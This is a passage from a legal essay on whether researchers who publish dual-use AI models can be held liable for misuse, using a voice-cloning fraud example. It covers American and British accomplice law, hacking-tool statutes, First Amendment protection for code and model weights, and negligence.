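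Mexico's claims failed on all of these. It alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers were corrupt but did not name those dealers, and the manufacturers sold only to independent distributors. Mexico had plausibly alleged only that the companies knew some unidentified dealers were breaking the law and could have done more to find them. The Court called that indifference rather than assistance. Mexico also complained that the companies had not stopped dealers from selling in bulk or from their homes. Kagan accepted that a responsible manufacturer might well impose such limits, but said failing to do so did not make a company an accomplice.

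The argument from marketing also failed. Colt sold a pistol called "El Jefe" and another engraved with a portrait of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. Cartel members liked these pistols, but law-abiding Hispanic Americans might like them too. An inference like the one from Paladin's catalogue is much weaker when the same advertisement appeals to many honest customers.

Mexico had relied on *Direct Sales*, but Kagan replied that the pharmacy in that case did more than sell to a known lawbreaker "as it would to all others". She thought it far from clear that merely continuing to supply a known rogue dealer, on the same terms as everyone else, could ever be aiding and abetting. Her reasoning bears directly on the researcher who sends a link to a self-declared fraudster, because the researcher also sends it to everyone else who asks.

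The Court had earlier left this point open in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), which arose from a drug deal at which somebody fired a gun. It held that an accomplice to the armed offence must have known about the gun early enough to walk away. In a footnote, the Court mentioned a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the gun will be used, and expressed no view on whether the owner was an accomplice. In *Smith & Wesson*, the Court cited this footnote to support the claim that incidental help is unlikely to count, but the footnote does not go that far. The shop owner's case is still undecided, though he now seems more likely than not to win in a federal court.

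### Copying machines and internet connections

Copyright law offers the closest comparison with software, because record and film companies have spent forty years suing people who make and supply copying tools. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for selling the Betamax video recorder. People could use it to pirate television programmes, but it was also "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a show to watch later, and that was enough to protect the seller.

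Under *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a product's lawful uses do not protect a seller who encourages unlawful ones. Grokster and a similar company distributed file-sharing software that could be used to share public-domain books, and they did not know when any particular user copied a song. But they had sought to attract users of Napster, a service that courts had shut down for piracy. They had also built no filter, and their advertising revenue grew as people used the software more. The Court held that a jury could find them liable for inducing infringement. It added that the lack of a filter would not have been enough by itself, but could support other evidence of intent.

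In *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a supplier with much more detailed knowledge of misuse. Cox provides internet connections to about six million subscribers. Over about two years, a firm working for the music companies sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that somebody had used for piracy. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

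All nine justices thought Cox should win. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough, even if the provider fails to act. According to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the majority abandoned a standard that appeals courts had applied for more than fifty years.

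Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but not with the rule. She pointed out that the rule would let a provider sell a connection, without liability, to a man who says the other company in town cut him off after years of piracy. She would have applied the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, which lets a court treat someone who is substantially certain of a result as having intended it. In her example, a person who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, could be liable for the shooting even if they would have preferred that it not happen.

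Sotomayor, however, thought the knowledge had to be specific. Cox could tell from a notice which connection had been used, but not whether the infringer was the subscriber, a teenage son or a neighbour. A connection might also serve a hospital or a smaller internet company with thousands of customers. Cox could be nearly sure that someone would infringe again on a particular connection without knowing who, and she thought it unreasonable to infer from this that Cox meant to help.

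The ordinary researcher is almost certain that some downloader is a fraudster. Even the two justices most willing to infer intent from knowledge would not infer it from that statistical near-certainty. They might well infer it if the researcher answered someone who had said he was a fraudster.

The majority's rule is about copyright, and Thomas relied on a reluctance to extend a form of liability that the Copyright Act does not mention. Federal fraud falls under the general aiding-and-abetting statute instead, but the Court applied that statute in *Smith & Wesson* and reached much the same result.

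### From generalized knowledge to help

In these cases, no supplier was liable merely for knowing that some customers would commit crimes with its product, even if it was certain of this and the crimes were many. Suppliers lost when they did something for the criminals that they did not do, or had no reason to do, for other customers. For example, Direct Sales gave discounts to a corrupt doctor, and Grokster sought out users who wanted to pirate copyrighted works.

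A researcher could help a fraudster without noticing. Suppose a user of her voice model writes on the project's discussion page that the people he calls keep hanging up because the voice sounds wrong when it asks for money, and she adjusts the model for him. Helping him would damage her defence more than 100,000 downloads would. Advertising the model as a way to fool relatives, or adding a feature that only a fraudster would want, would also hurt her defence. A statement that the model defeats banks' voice checks is harder to interpret. It could be an advertisement to thieves, but security researchers also publish such findings so that banks will stop relying on the checks.

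By the same reasoning, leaving out a safeguard or publishing something that criminals happen to like is not aiding and abetting. Even continued distribution after a known crime seems to be weaker evidence of intent than it was when Judge Coffin counted it against Paladin. The gun manufacturers and Cox both kept selling, and the Court did not infer in either case that they wanted the crimes to happen. Unlike Paladin, both sold something with obvious lawful uses.

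This gives suppliers a perverse incentive not to look into what their customers are doing. They are safe while they remain indifferent, and looking may give them specific knowledge. Sotomayor made a similar complaint when she said that Cox was now free to abandon its system of warnings. American accomplice law does not reward researchers for monitoring misuse, so the incentive to do it has to come from other rules.

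### Roman Storm and Tornado Cash

The prosecution of Roman Storm, one of the developers of Tornado Cash, tested how some of these ideas apply to people who write software. The program hides the origin of cryptocurrency. Users pay into a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, so outsiders cannot tell which deposit belongs to which withdrawal. Some people want this for ordinary privacy, since anyone can read the record of transactions. Hackers also used it, including a North Korean group that hid hundreds of millions of dollars with it. The core of the program ran automatically on the Ethereum network, and by 2020 its developers had given up the power to alter it.

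In 2023 federal prosecutors in New York charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions on North Korea, and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. His supporters said the government was prosecuting him for writing code. Prosecutors replied that he had run a business, with a website most users relied on and a token he profited from, and had kept it going while he knew criminals were using it.

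In August 2025 the jury convicted him of conspiracy to run an unlicensed business and could not agree on the other two charges. The underlying offence covers transmitting money that the defendant knows comes from crime, whether or not he wants to help the criminals. The verdict is therefore consistent with the cases on suppliers. A legislature can make knowledge sufficient for a particular activity, as Congress did here for moving money, even though the general law of aiding and abetting requires more.

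Two weeks later Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said in a speech that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He added that the department would not approve new charges of this type over software that is truly decentralised, only automates transactions between users, and gives nobody else control of their money. Developers welcomed the speech, but it offers them limited protection. The policy does not bind courts, a later administration can withdraw it, and "ill-intent" is vague enough that it could include knowing about misuse. The speech also did not end Storm's case. He asked the judge to set aside his conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked for a second trial on the two undecided charges.

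Whether the voice-cloning researcher is comparable to Storm depends on how much she keeps doing after release. If she uploads the weights and leaves, she resembles the kind of developer described in the government's policy. If she runs a website where people clone voices for a fee, she is closer to Storm as the jury saw him, although no licensing law like the one for money transmitters applies to synthetic speech.

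### English law and the helper who believes

English judges have long been less forgiving of suppliers who don't care how their goods are used. In *National Coal Board v. Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator at a colliery saw that a lorry was overloaded but gave its driver the ticket he needed to leave. The court held the operator's employer guilty of aiding the driver's offence. Mr Justice Devlin observed that a man who sells a gun for use in a murder is an accomplice even if he cares only about the money, so he would have convicted the gun-shop owner on whom the US Supreme Court expressed no view.

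The UK Supreme Court narrowed the law of complicity in *R v Jogee* (2016). Ameen Jogee had urged on a friend who then stabbed a man to death. For about thirty years, courts had convicted people in his position of murder if they took part in one crime and foresaw that a companion might commit another. The judges decided that this was a mistake. A helper must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and foresight is only evidence of that intention. But the judges also warned that intention is not the same as desire, so a supplier who knowingly equips a murderer can still be complicit even if he regrets it.

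Parliament added wider offences in the Serious Crime Act 2007, under which a person can be guilty of assisting a crime even if nobody commits it. Section 44 requires that she intend to assist. Section 45 requires only that she believe someone will commit the offence and that her act will assist it. Section 46 covers a person who believes her act will assist one or more of several offences but does not know which. The Court of Appeal upheld the section 46 conviction of Omar Sadique, who had supplied drug dealers with lawful chemicals for diluting cocaine.

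These sections are much more dangerous than American law for a researcher with generalized knowledge. The wording of section 45 does not require her to know who will commit the fraud. She must believe that somebody will, and suspecting that somebody might is not enough. Oddly, her position therefore depends on how popular her model is, even though the risk per download stays the same. If one downloader in 10,000 is a fraudster and 500 people download it, there is about a 5% chance that at least one is a fraudster, and she can honestly say that she did not expect any fraud. With 100,000 downloads, she is practically certain that there will be some.

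To avoid conviction, she must prove under section 50 that she acted reasonably in the circumstances as she knew them, or as she reasonably believed them to be. The court must consider how serious the expected offence was, the purpose for which she says she was acting, and any authority she claims to have had. In England, the main question would therefore be whether her research was worth the risk. An American court need not consider that question if she did not mean to help the fraudster. Most published research would presumably pass the English test, but innocent motives might not protect a researcher who released a model with a trivial benefit and a grave danger.

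Section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006 creates a narrower offence that fits the example more closely. It applies to anyone who makes or supplies an article, including a program, either knowing that it is designed or adapted for use in fraud or intending someone to use it for fraud. An ordinary voice model is not designed for fraud, so the researcher would commit this offence only if she intended someone to use it for fraud.

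### Hacking tools in Britain and Germany

Computer security researchers have had to deal with such offences for longer than other researchers, because they routinely write programs that break into computers to find out whether somebody else could. Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006, makes it an offence to make or supply a tool intending someone to use it for hacking. It also makes it an offence to supply a tool "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking, and unlike the Serious Crime Act, it provides no defence of acting reasonably.

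It is hard to decide whether misuse must be likely for each copy of a tool or for the program as a whole. If one user in 10,000 is dishonest, any given copy is very unlikely to be used for hacking, but if the tool is popular, some copy almost certainly will be. Under the second reading, anyone who publishes a popular security tool is a criminal, which would be absurd because companies depend on these tools to protect themselves. Crown Prosecution Service guidance directs prosecutors to consider whether a tool is widely available through legitimate channels and widely used for legitimate purposes. They should also consider how much thought the suspect gave to who would receive it, including whether he sent it to a vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. Vetting recipients therefore helps a researcher here, whereas it could count against her under the bomb-making statute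 in *Arthur*.

Since 2007, section 202c of the German Criminal Code has punished people who prepare certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit them. This alarmed security specialists, because many of their programs look like the ones the law targets. The head of a security company, a university lecturer who gave such programs to students, and a private computer user complained to the Federal Constitutional Court.

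In 2009 the court dismissed the complaints as inadmissible because the section, properly read, did not threaten the complainants. It covered a program only if someone had developed or modified it with the aim of committing these offences, and that aim had to show outwardly, for example in the program's design or its maker's advertising. Being suitable for crime, or even particularly suitable, was not enough, so dual-use tools were outside the definition. A lecturer who handled genuine malware to test systems lawfully was also safe, because he was not preparing a crime.

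The result is very close to the American rule in *Cox*. Both courts look for encouragement or a design that serves wrongdoing, and give little weight to the supplier's knowledge of what strangers may do. The British "likely to be used" test reaches further, and only prosecutors' restraint and a sensible reading of "likely" keep it from reaching much too far.

### Offences aimed at AI tools

Legislators have begun to write rules for particular kinds of AI system that specify in more detail what makers must do or avoid. People have retrained open-weight image models on photographs of real child sexual abuse to produce new images of it. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator of such images. The definition covers anything "made or adapted for use" in creating them. A general image model is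 not covered merely because somebody could misuse it, so liability falls on the person who retrains it on abuse images rather than on its original developer.

That line is sensible, but it puts no pressure on the original author to make retraining harder. The Act does deal with another obstacle to safer models. Testing whether a model can produce abuse images means producing them, which is a crime, so the Act lets the government authorise developers and child-protection organisations to run the tests.

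The European Union has gone further by amending its AI Act. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans "nudification" systems, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems that a provider puts on the market for that purpose. It also covers systems capable of producing such images if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it, even if the provider does not want anyone to make the images or know of anyone who will.

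American accomplice law, as the Supreme Court described it in *Smith & Wesson*, treats a supplier's failure to take a precaution as mere inaction, while the European rule makes that failure the violation. The European rule thus creates the "independent duty to act" that Kagan said could change the result. A legislature is better placed than a judge to create such a duty because it can limit the duty to a specific harm and say in advance what the duty requires.

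The AI Act's general exemption for free software does not cover prohibited systems, so open-source developers cannot rely on it. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but it is doubtful whether that exemption helps a developer who offers a system to the public. The hardest question for developers who release open weights will be what counts as a reasonable measure. A court might accept a removable filter if nothing better were possible, but developers can also remove sexual images from the training data, which is much harder for others to undo.

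## Free-speech protection for papers, code and model weights

An American legislature that wanted to copy Europe's new ban on certain image generators would have to take the First Amendment into account, as would the mother in the voice-cloning example if she sued the researcher. How far the amendment protects a researcher depends on what the researcher published, and on whether the government tries to block publication or punishes it afterwards.

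### True information that helps criminals

The Supreme Court has not set a general rule for true, useful information that also helps people commit crimes. *Brandenburg* protects most advocacy of lawbreaking, and *Giboney* denies protection to speech that is part of a crime, but neither covers a chemistry textbook that someone uses to build a bomb.

Volokh's *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005) collects dozens of examples, including articles on flaws in operating systems, newspaper reports that name a witness, and advice on avoiding a tax audit. He thinks they all raise one problem, which judges have wrongly treated as separate problems in copyright, privacy, national security and other fields. A rule made for one example may therefore affect the others in ways the judge didn't expect. If courts punished the publisher of *Hit Man* under a rule that nobody may knowingly help criminals, the same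 rule would expose the publishers of many textbooks and newspapers to liability.

Most such speech has lawful uses, and the same details often help both honest and dishonest readers. People who know how a crime works can fix the weakness that made it possible or argue for a better law. A bank, for example, would struggle to test its voice checks without knowing what voice-cloning software can do.

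Volokh would therefore let the government restrict speech that substantially helps crime in only three situations:

- The speaker tells a few people who she knows are likely to use the information for a crime.
- She publishes something with virtually no lawful use, such as other people's passwords or social security numbers.
- The information could lead to extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack. Here Volokh would allow a restriction even if the speech is valuable.

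He is confident only about speech to known criminals. He worries that judges will draw the other lines badly, or that later courts will broaden them.

This test strongly protects the ordinary researcher who publishes to everyone, but not the one who sends her link to a self-declared fraudster. Surprisingly, it would also protect the researcher who hates the banks and hopes for thefts, because she publishes to everyone, her model has lawful uses, and its misuse won't kill large numbers of people. Even *Hit Man* would apparently be protected, because Volokh thinks most of its readers were probably curious or wanted a vicarious thrill, and he counts that as a lawful use.

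### Volokh's doubts about intent

Many lawyers would make intent decisive in the case of the malicious researcher, as the Department of Justice and the Fourth Circuit did. Volokh argues against this in *The Freedom of Speech and Bad Purposes* (2016), because an author's purpose does not change what readers learn or what they do with it. After Paladin withdrew *Hit Man*, opponents of censorship posted the text online, and by 2005 Volokh could find eight copies with two searches. A law against intentionally helping murderers would not cover the people who posted it, though a murderer could learn as much from their copies as from Paladin's.

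Volokh also fears that jurors will misjudge a publisher's purpose. Suppose the police tell the publisher of a chemistry textbook that they keep finding it in bomb-makers' laboratories. If the law protects him when he knowingly continues to sell it, Volokh thinks he should not lose that protection because a jury decides that he secretly approved. If he could, honest publishers would hold back too, because they could not be sure that a jury would believe them. Judge Gregory, dissenting in *Arthur*, preferred an intent standard because a speaker always knows her own intent. She does, but that reassures her only if the jury can also tell what she intended.

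The Supreme Court's statements conflict on whether a speaker's aims matter. In 2007 Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a speaker's motivation is "entirely irrelevant" to constitutional protection, but the *Brandenburg* test depends partly on what the speaker is trying to bring about.

Volokh is right that a given file does the same damage whoever uploads it, but purpose affects which files people make and where they promote them. A publisher who wants thefts to happen has a reason to add whatever thieves need and to tell them about it. If courts ignore purpose, they must also either protect her or put honest authors who publish similar things at legal risk. Volokh would protect her, but her purpose still counts against her under *Rice* and the federal statute on bomb-making information.

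### The harms that Volokh's exceptions leave out

Volokh uses "extraordinary harm" to mean something like tens of thousands of deaths in a single incident, so a widely published guide to a weapon that could kill 500 people would be protected if it had some lawful use. Fraud would never count as extraordinary harm, however much of it there was, because each theft is a separate incident.

Volokh answers that a broader exception would itself do harm. One paper he discusses described how to make a vaccine-resistant mousepox virus, a technique that might also work on smallpox. The paper increased the threat, but it also helped alert governments to it. Secrecy makes everyone less safe if it slows defensive research more than it slows attackers. It also requires more trust in officials than free-speech law normally allows. An exception with a very high threshold is clearly unusual, so judges are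 less likely to extend it to milder dangers. Volokh does not want judges to multiply the harm by its probability, because nobody can estimate the chance that a terrorist will use a particular paper.

Volokh also rejects the compromise of sparing authors from prison but making them compensate victims. A builder who uses explosives can pay for the damage out of his profits, and if they don't cover it, the work was probably not worth doing. The author of a useful paper receives only a small part of the good it does. If she has to pay for all the harm, she may not publish even when the good is much greater. Liability would also do little to deter a student with no money. Volokh's argument is strong for an academic who gives her model away, but much weaker for a company that sells access to one and collects a good share of the benefit.

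Finally, Volokh argues that bans achieve little once copies are easy to find online. That was true of *Hit Man* by 2005, but it is less true of an unpublished capability advance, because the stranger has no copies to find until the researcher uploads her model. A ban could work before then, but American courts are especially hostile to bans imposed before publication.

### The hydrogen bomb article

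A prior restraint is an official order or licensing rule that stops people from publishing. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, partly because the public cannot judge what it never sees. The Supreme Court suggested in 1931 that a government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships, but in 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

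*United States v. Progressive* (1979) began when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a freelance journalist, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. He wanted to show that official secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts disclosure of certain data on nuclear weapons.

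Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979. He accepted that nobody was going to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. Although wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, he feared that wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear war.

The magazine appealed, but the appeals court never ruled on the injunction. In September a small newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

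The case is a weak precedent because it is only one trial judge's preliminary ruling. Volokh still expects other judges to block publication, as Warren did, when the danger is great enough, and he would rather give them a narrow exception for risks of mass death than let them invent a broad one. He points out that a test of intent would not have helped the government, because the magazine was not trying to help anyone commit a crime.

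The injunction failed in practice because other people could work out the same things Morland had. It might have succeeded against a publisher who held something others could not easily reproduce, such as the unreleased weights of an expensive model.

### Source code

Research papers in ordinary language are plainly speech. Computer code is harder to classify because people can read it and machines can run it. Three appeals courts considered this question about 25 years ago, and Judge Krause of the Third Circuit reviews their decisions in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

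Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and export rules required him to get a licence before he published it. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him. The majority distinguished source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, the version a machine runs. Cryptographers used source code to state their ideas exactly and to check one another's work, so the majority treated it as expression. The dissenting judge thought it was a tool for encrypting messages. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that the State Department then settled and let Bernstein post his work. The opinion has no legal force, though judges still cite it.

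In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code to show how computers work. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The government could still regulate what code does if the regulation passed intermediate scrutiny, which requires that it serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and not burden much more speech than necessary.

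*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how limited this protection may be. Eric Corley had posted a program for decrypting DVDs. The Second Circuit held that a programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech, but that code, even object code, can be speech when one programmer shares it with another. But the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the federal ban on such programs because it targeted what the program did to DVDs. The order against Corley barred him from posting the program and from linking to other sites that carried it, so a researcher who only sends someone a link may also face liability.

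### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns. One of them produces the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that the company had settled an earlier dispute when New Jersey took action against it in 2018. The state made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey, except a licensed gun manufacturer, digital files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts.

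In February 2026, Krause and two colleagues rejected the company's argument that all code is speech. They held that the First Amendment can cover code, but only if the person claiming protection shows that the particular use of it communicates ideas. Code that merely makes a machine do something isn't covered. Krause considers a musical score a poor comparison, because playing music is always expressive and running a program often isn't. Borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, she says that robbing a bank isn't speech, even though it may be an excellent way to teach someone how to rob one.

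The ruling was a narrow win for New Jersey. The company's complaint had grouped print-ready files with plain text about gun assembly and gun law, and the company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it explain which files did what. The appeals court dismissed the case for that reason, without deciding whether New Jersey's law would survive a challenge from someone who showed that her files were expressive.

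The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. The Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*), but the order does not mean the justices will take the case.

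### Model weights

Vagle (October 2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. The court decisions on code can be read either way. Weights are set by a computer during training, not written by a programmer like source code, and nobody can find an idea by reading the resulting numbers. The argument that weights are speech is therefore weak under *Bernstein*, where the majority relied on how cryptographers read and write source code. It is stronger under *Corley*, because researchers share weights with one another and learn from them by probing and retraining the model.

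Under the Third Circuit's test, whether model weights are protected speech may depend on who downloads them. A laboratory studying how a model imitates voices can plausibly claim that the weights convey information to it, while a customer who only wants an audiobook read aloud cannot. But the researcher uploads the same file for both, and Krause's opinion does not settle how a court should treat it.

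Even if weights are speech, the government might still be able to restrict them for what they do, as it restricted Corley's program. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly concludes that the free-speech objections to SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models that the governor vetoed in 2024, were quite weak. Its authors agreed on this even though they disagreed about whether the bill was good policy.

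Volokh is less sure about cases of this kind. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Free Speech and Computer Code*, he compares gun files to a device that plugs into a printer and makes it produce a gun. The government could ban the device, even though engineers might learn from taking it apart, so perhaps it can ban the files. But it probably could not ban a book on gunsmithing, and a file is also a set of instructions. He then imagines a printer that can follow a book written in English. If the government may ban anything a machine can act on, it could ban that book.

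Volokh thought such a printer might be decades away. For software, much of the change has already happened, because a coding agent can turn a clear description of a method into a working program. He suggests that the book could stay protected because a ban on it, unlike a ban on specialised files, would stop people from explaining the same thing in English. He admits that this distinction may be too fine. It would let the researcher publish her paper even if the government banned her weights, but her colleagues could no longer examine the model itself.

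Vagle recommends that any licensing scheme for weights include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech. Courts have long required such protections where officials license speech. Since *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the censor has had to decide promptly, justify any refusal and allow quick review by a court. Including these protections for weights seems sensible, because they would burden the government little and a scheme without them will probably fail if weights turn out to be speech.

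The government already uses licences to control access to models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a June order from the Commerce Department that required the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone until July. Those models were hosted, whereas a licence for open weights would have to come before release to be of much use, so the government would be asking for the kind of control that Bernstein fought.

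### A right to publish

The First Amendment limits what the government and the courts may do to the researcher, but it does not show that she was right to publish. Volokh's main reasons for protecting her are that jurors may misjudge her purpose and that officials may abuse a broad exception. Neither helps her decide whether to upload the model, because she knows her own purpose and is not deciding how much power officials should have. His test would protect a researcher who publishes in the hope that others will use her work to steal, even though she has tried to get people robbed.

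The First Amendment does not require private organisations to help a researcher publish. A journal can reject her paper and a hosting company can refuse her files without violating her free-speech rights. Her colleagues can also call her reckless, because the amendment protects their speech too.

Judge Warren's injunction does not show that Morland was wrong to write his article, because that depends on how much the article would have helped a government that wanted a hydrogen bomb and how much the public gained from learning that a journalist could work out the secret.

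## Negligence and foreseeable misuse

In three of the four variants of the voice-cloning example, the researcher does not want anyone to steal. The mother's best chance of compensation is therefore to sue for negligence, which does not require her to prove that the researcher intended the theft or even thought of it. She has to show that the researcher owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. To prove causation, she must show that the loss would not have happened without the breach (factual cause) and that the connection between them is close enough to make it fair for the researcher to pay (proximate cause).

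The First Amendment may end a negligence suit early. Judge Coffin dismissed a negligence claim against the publisher of *Hit Man* because the claim concerned the book's content, and a claim about a research paper would probably fail for the same reason. A claim about model weights has a better chance because courts have not settled whether weights are speech.

### A duty to strangers

Under section 7 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. The Restatement summarises the law of torts, or civil wrongs, and judges often follow it, although it does not bind them. According to Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

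The word "physical" is a serious problem for the mother, who lost $20,000 but suffered no injury. As Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, courts often dismiss claims for purely economic loss, partly because such losses can spread without obvious limit. Courts make exceptions, such as for professional malpractice and some data breaches, but none clearly fits her case. She would have a much stronger case if the stranger had used her son's voice to make her open the front door and had then beaten her.

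Ramakrishnan considers this gap a defect in the law. He thinks courts should recognise a duty where a model itself behaves like a criminal, such as a sales agent that defrauds a customer. That would not obviously help the mother, because the stranger committed the fraud and the model only read out his script.

A decision about an older kind of impersonation also counts against her. In *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003), Kenneth Huggins sued several banks that had issued credit cards to a man pretending to be him, for what he called negligent enablement of imposter fraud. The Supreme Court of South Carolina accepted that the harm was foreseeable but held that the banks owed him no duty because their relationship with him was too remote. The banks had at least dealt with the impostor, whereas the researcher has had no contact with the stranger or the mother.

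Even when somebody is physically hurt, courts often find no duty if the defendant only sold a lawful product that a criminal misused. The commentary to section 19 of the Restatement gives the example of shops that sell cars and guns. These shops can foresee that a few customers will drive badly or shoot people, but the commentary warns against simply letting juries decide whether a shop should have screened its customers better. A judge should first consider how such liability would affect an ordinary and accepted trade. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether a buyer has a driving licence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that some courts have also protected gun manufacturers, partly because they thought liability would be bad for society or too hard for courts to administer. A finding of "no duty"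 in these cases is a policy decision and does not imply that the harm was unforeseeable.

Holding something dangerous enough can create a duty to guard against its criminal use by others. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), brought after someone posted anthrax to a Florida newspaper office and killed an employee, the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory storing anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. Ramakrishnan infers that a company which fails to protect the weights of a very dangerous model could be liable for what a thief does with them. It would be strange, however, if a company owed the public more care in protecting a model from theft than in deciding whether to publish it. A court could reply that publication also helps honest users, whereas poor security helps only thieves. That seems right for a voice model but would be a poor defence for publishing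 something nearly as dangerous as anthrax.

Courts have long held people liable for negligent entrustment, which means handing something dangerous to a person they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. The researcher who sends the link to the self-declared fraudster is closer to that lender than to a car dealer. She might still escape liability because the mother's loss was purely economic, but she could not plausibly argue that the law expected her to screen 100,000 strangers.

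### Comparing the cost of care with the cost of harm

If the researcher does owe a duty, the next question is how much care it required. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known answer in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. The bargee responsible for it had been away for 21 hours. Under Hand's test, a person who omits a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Since few precautions remove a risk completely, B should be compared with the expected loss that the precaution would avert.

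Suppose again, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people download the voice model and one in 10,000 is a fraudster. If each of the ten fraudsters steals $100,000 in total, the expected loss is $1 million.

The researcher could add an inaudible watermark to the model's speech so that telephone companies can detect it. This would cost her $30,000. Some fraudsters will strip out the watermark, so it would avert only a tenth of the losses, or $100,000. The burden is smaller than the loss averted, so leaving out the watermark is negligent.

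She could also vet everyone who wants the weights. That costs $20,000 in staff time, but it delays honest users and deters some of them. If this costs them $30 each on average, the total burden is about $3 million. Vetting averts 80% of the losses, or $800,000, so she is not negligent if she releases the model openly.

If one downloader in 1,000 is a fraudster, the expected loss rises to $10 million, vetting averts $8 million of it, and open release becomes negligent. Whether open release is negligent therefore depends on the true proportion of fraudsters, which nobody knows.

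The result also depends heavily on whose burden B includes. If B included only the researcher's own expenses, vetting would have been required from the start, because $20,000 is far less than $800,000. American courts usually consider the value of the defendant's conduct to society, so B should also include the inconvenience to honest users. In practice, jurors rarely do this calculation. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they just decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

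The standard is also the same for everyone in the field. Choi points out that an unpaid hobbyist who builds models must take the same care as a paid expert. They don't have to adopt the latest safety research, but not knowing a common technique is no defense. A mathematician whose theorem is used in a speech model ten years later is much less likely to be found negligent, because she could not have estimated the risk and had no obvious precaution to take.

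### What other researchers do

A jury that cannot quantify the risk may ask what careful people in the field normally do. Van der Merwe and colleagues say courts generally treat failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Compliance is a weaker defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that working radios would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole trade can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

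Doctors and lawyers are in a better position because professional custom usually sets their standard of care. A doctor who follows a respectable minority school of thought has taken due care, even if most doctors disagree with it. Choi thinks this approach might suit AI developers, whose methods change quickly and who often disagree about good practice. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* suggests going further by protecting any company that meets agreed best practices.

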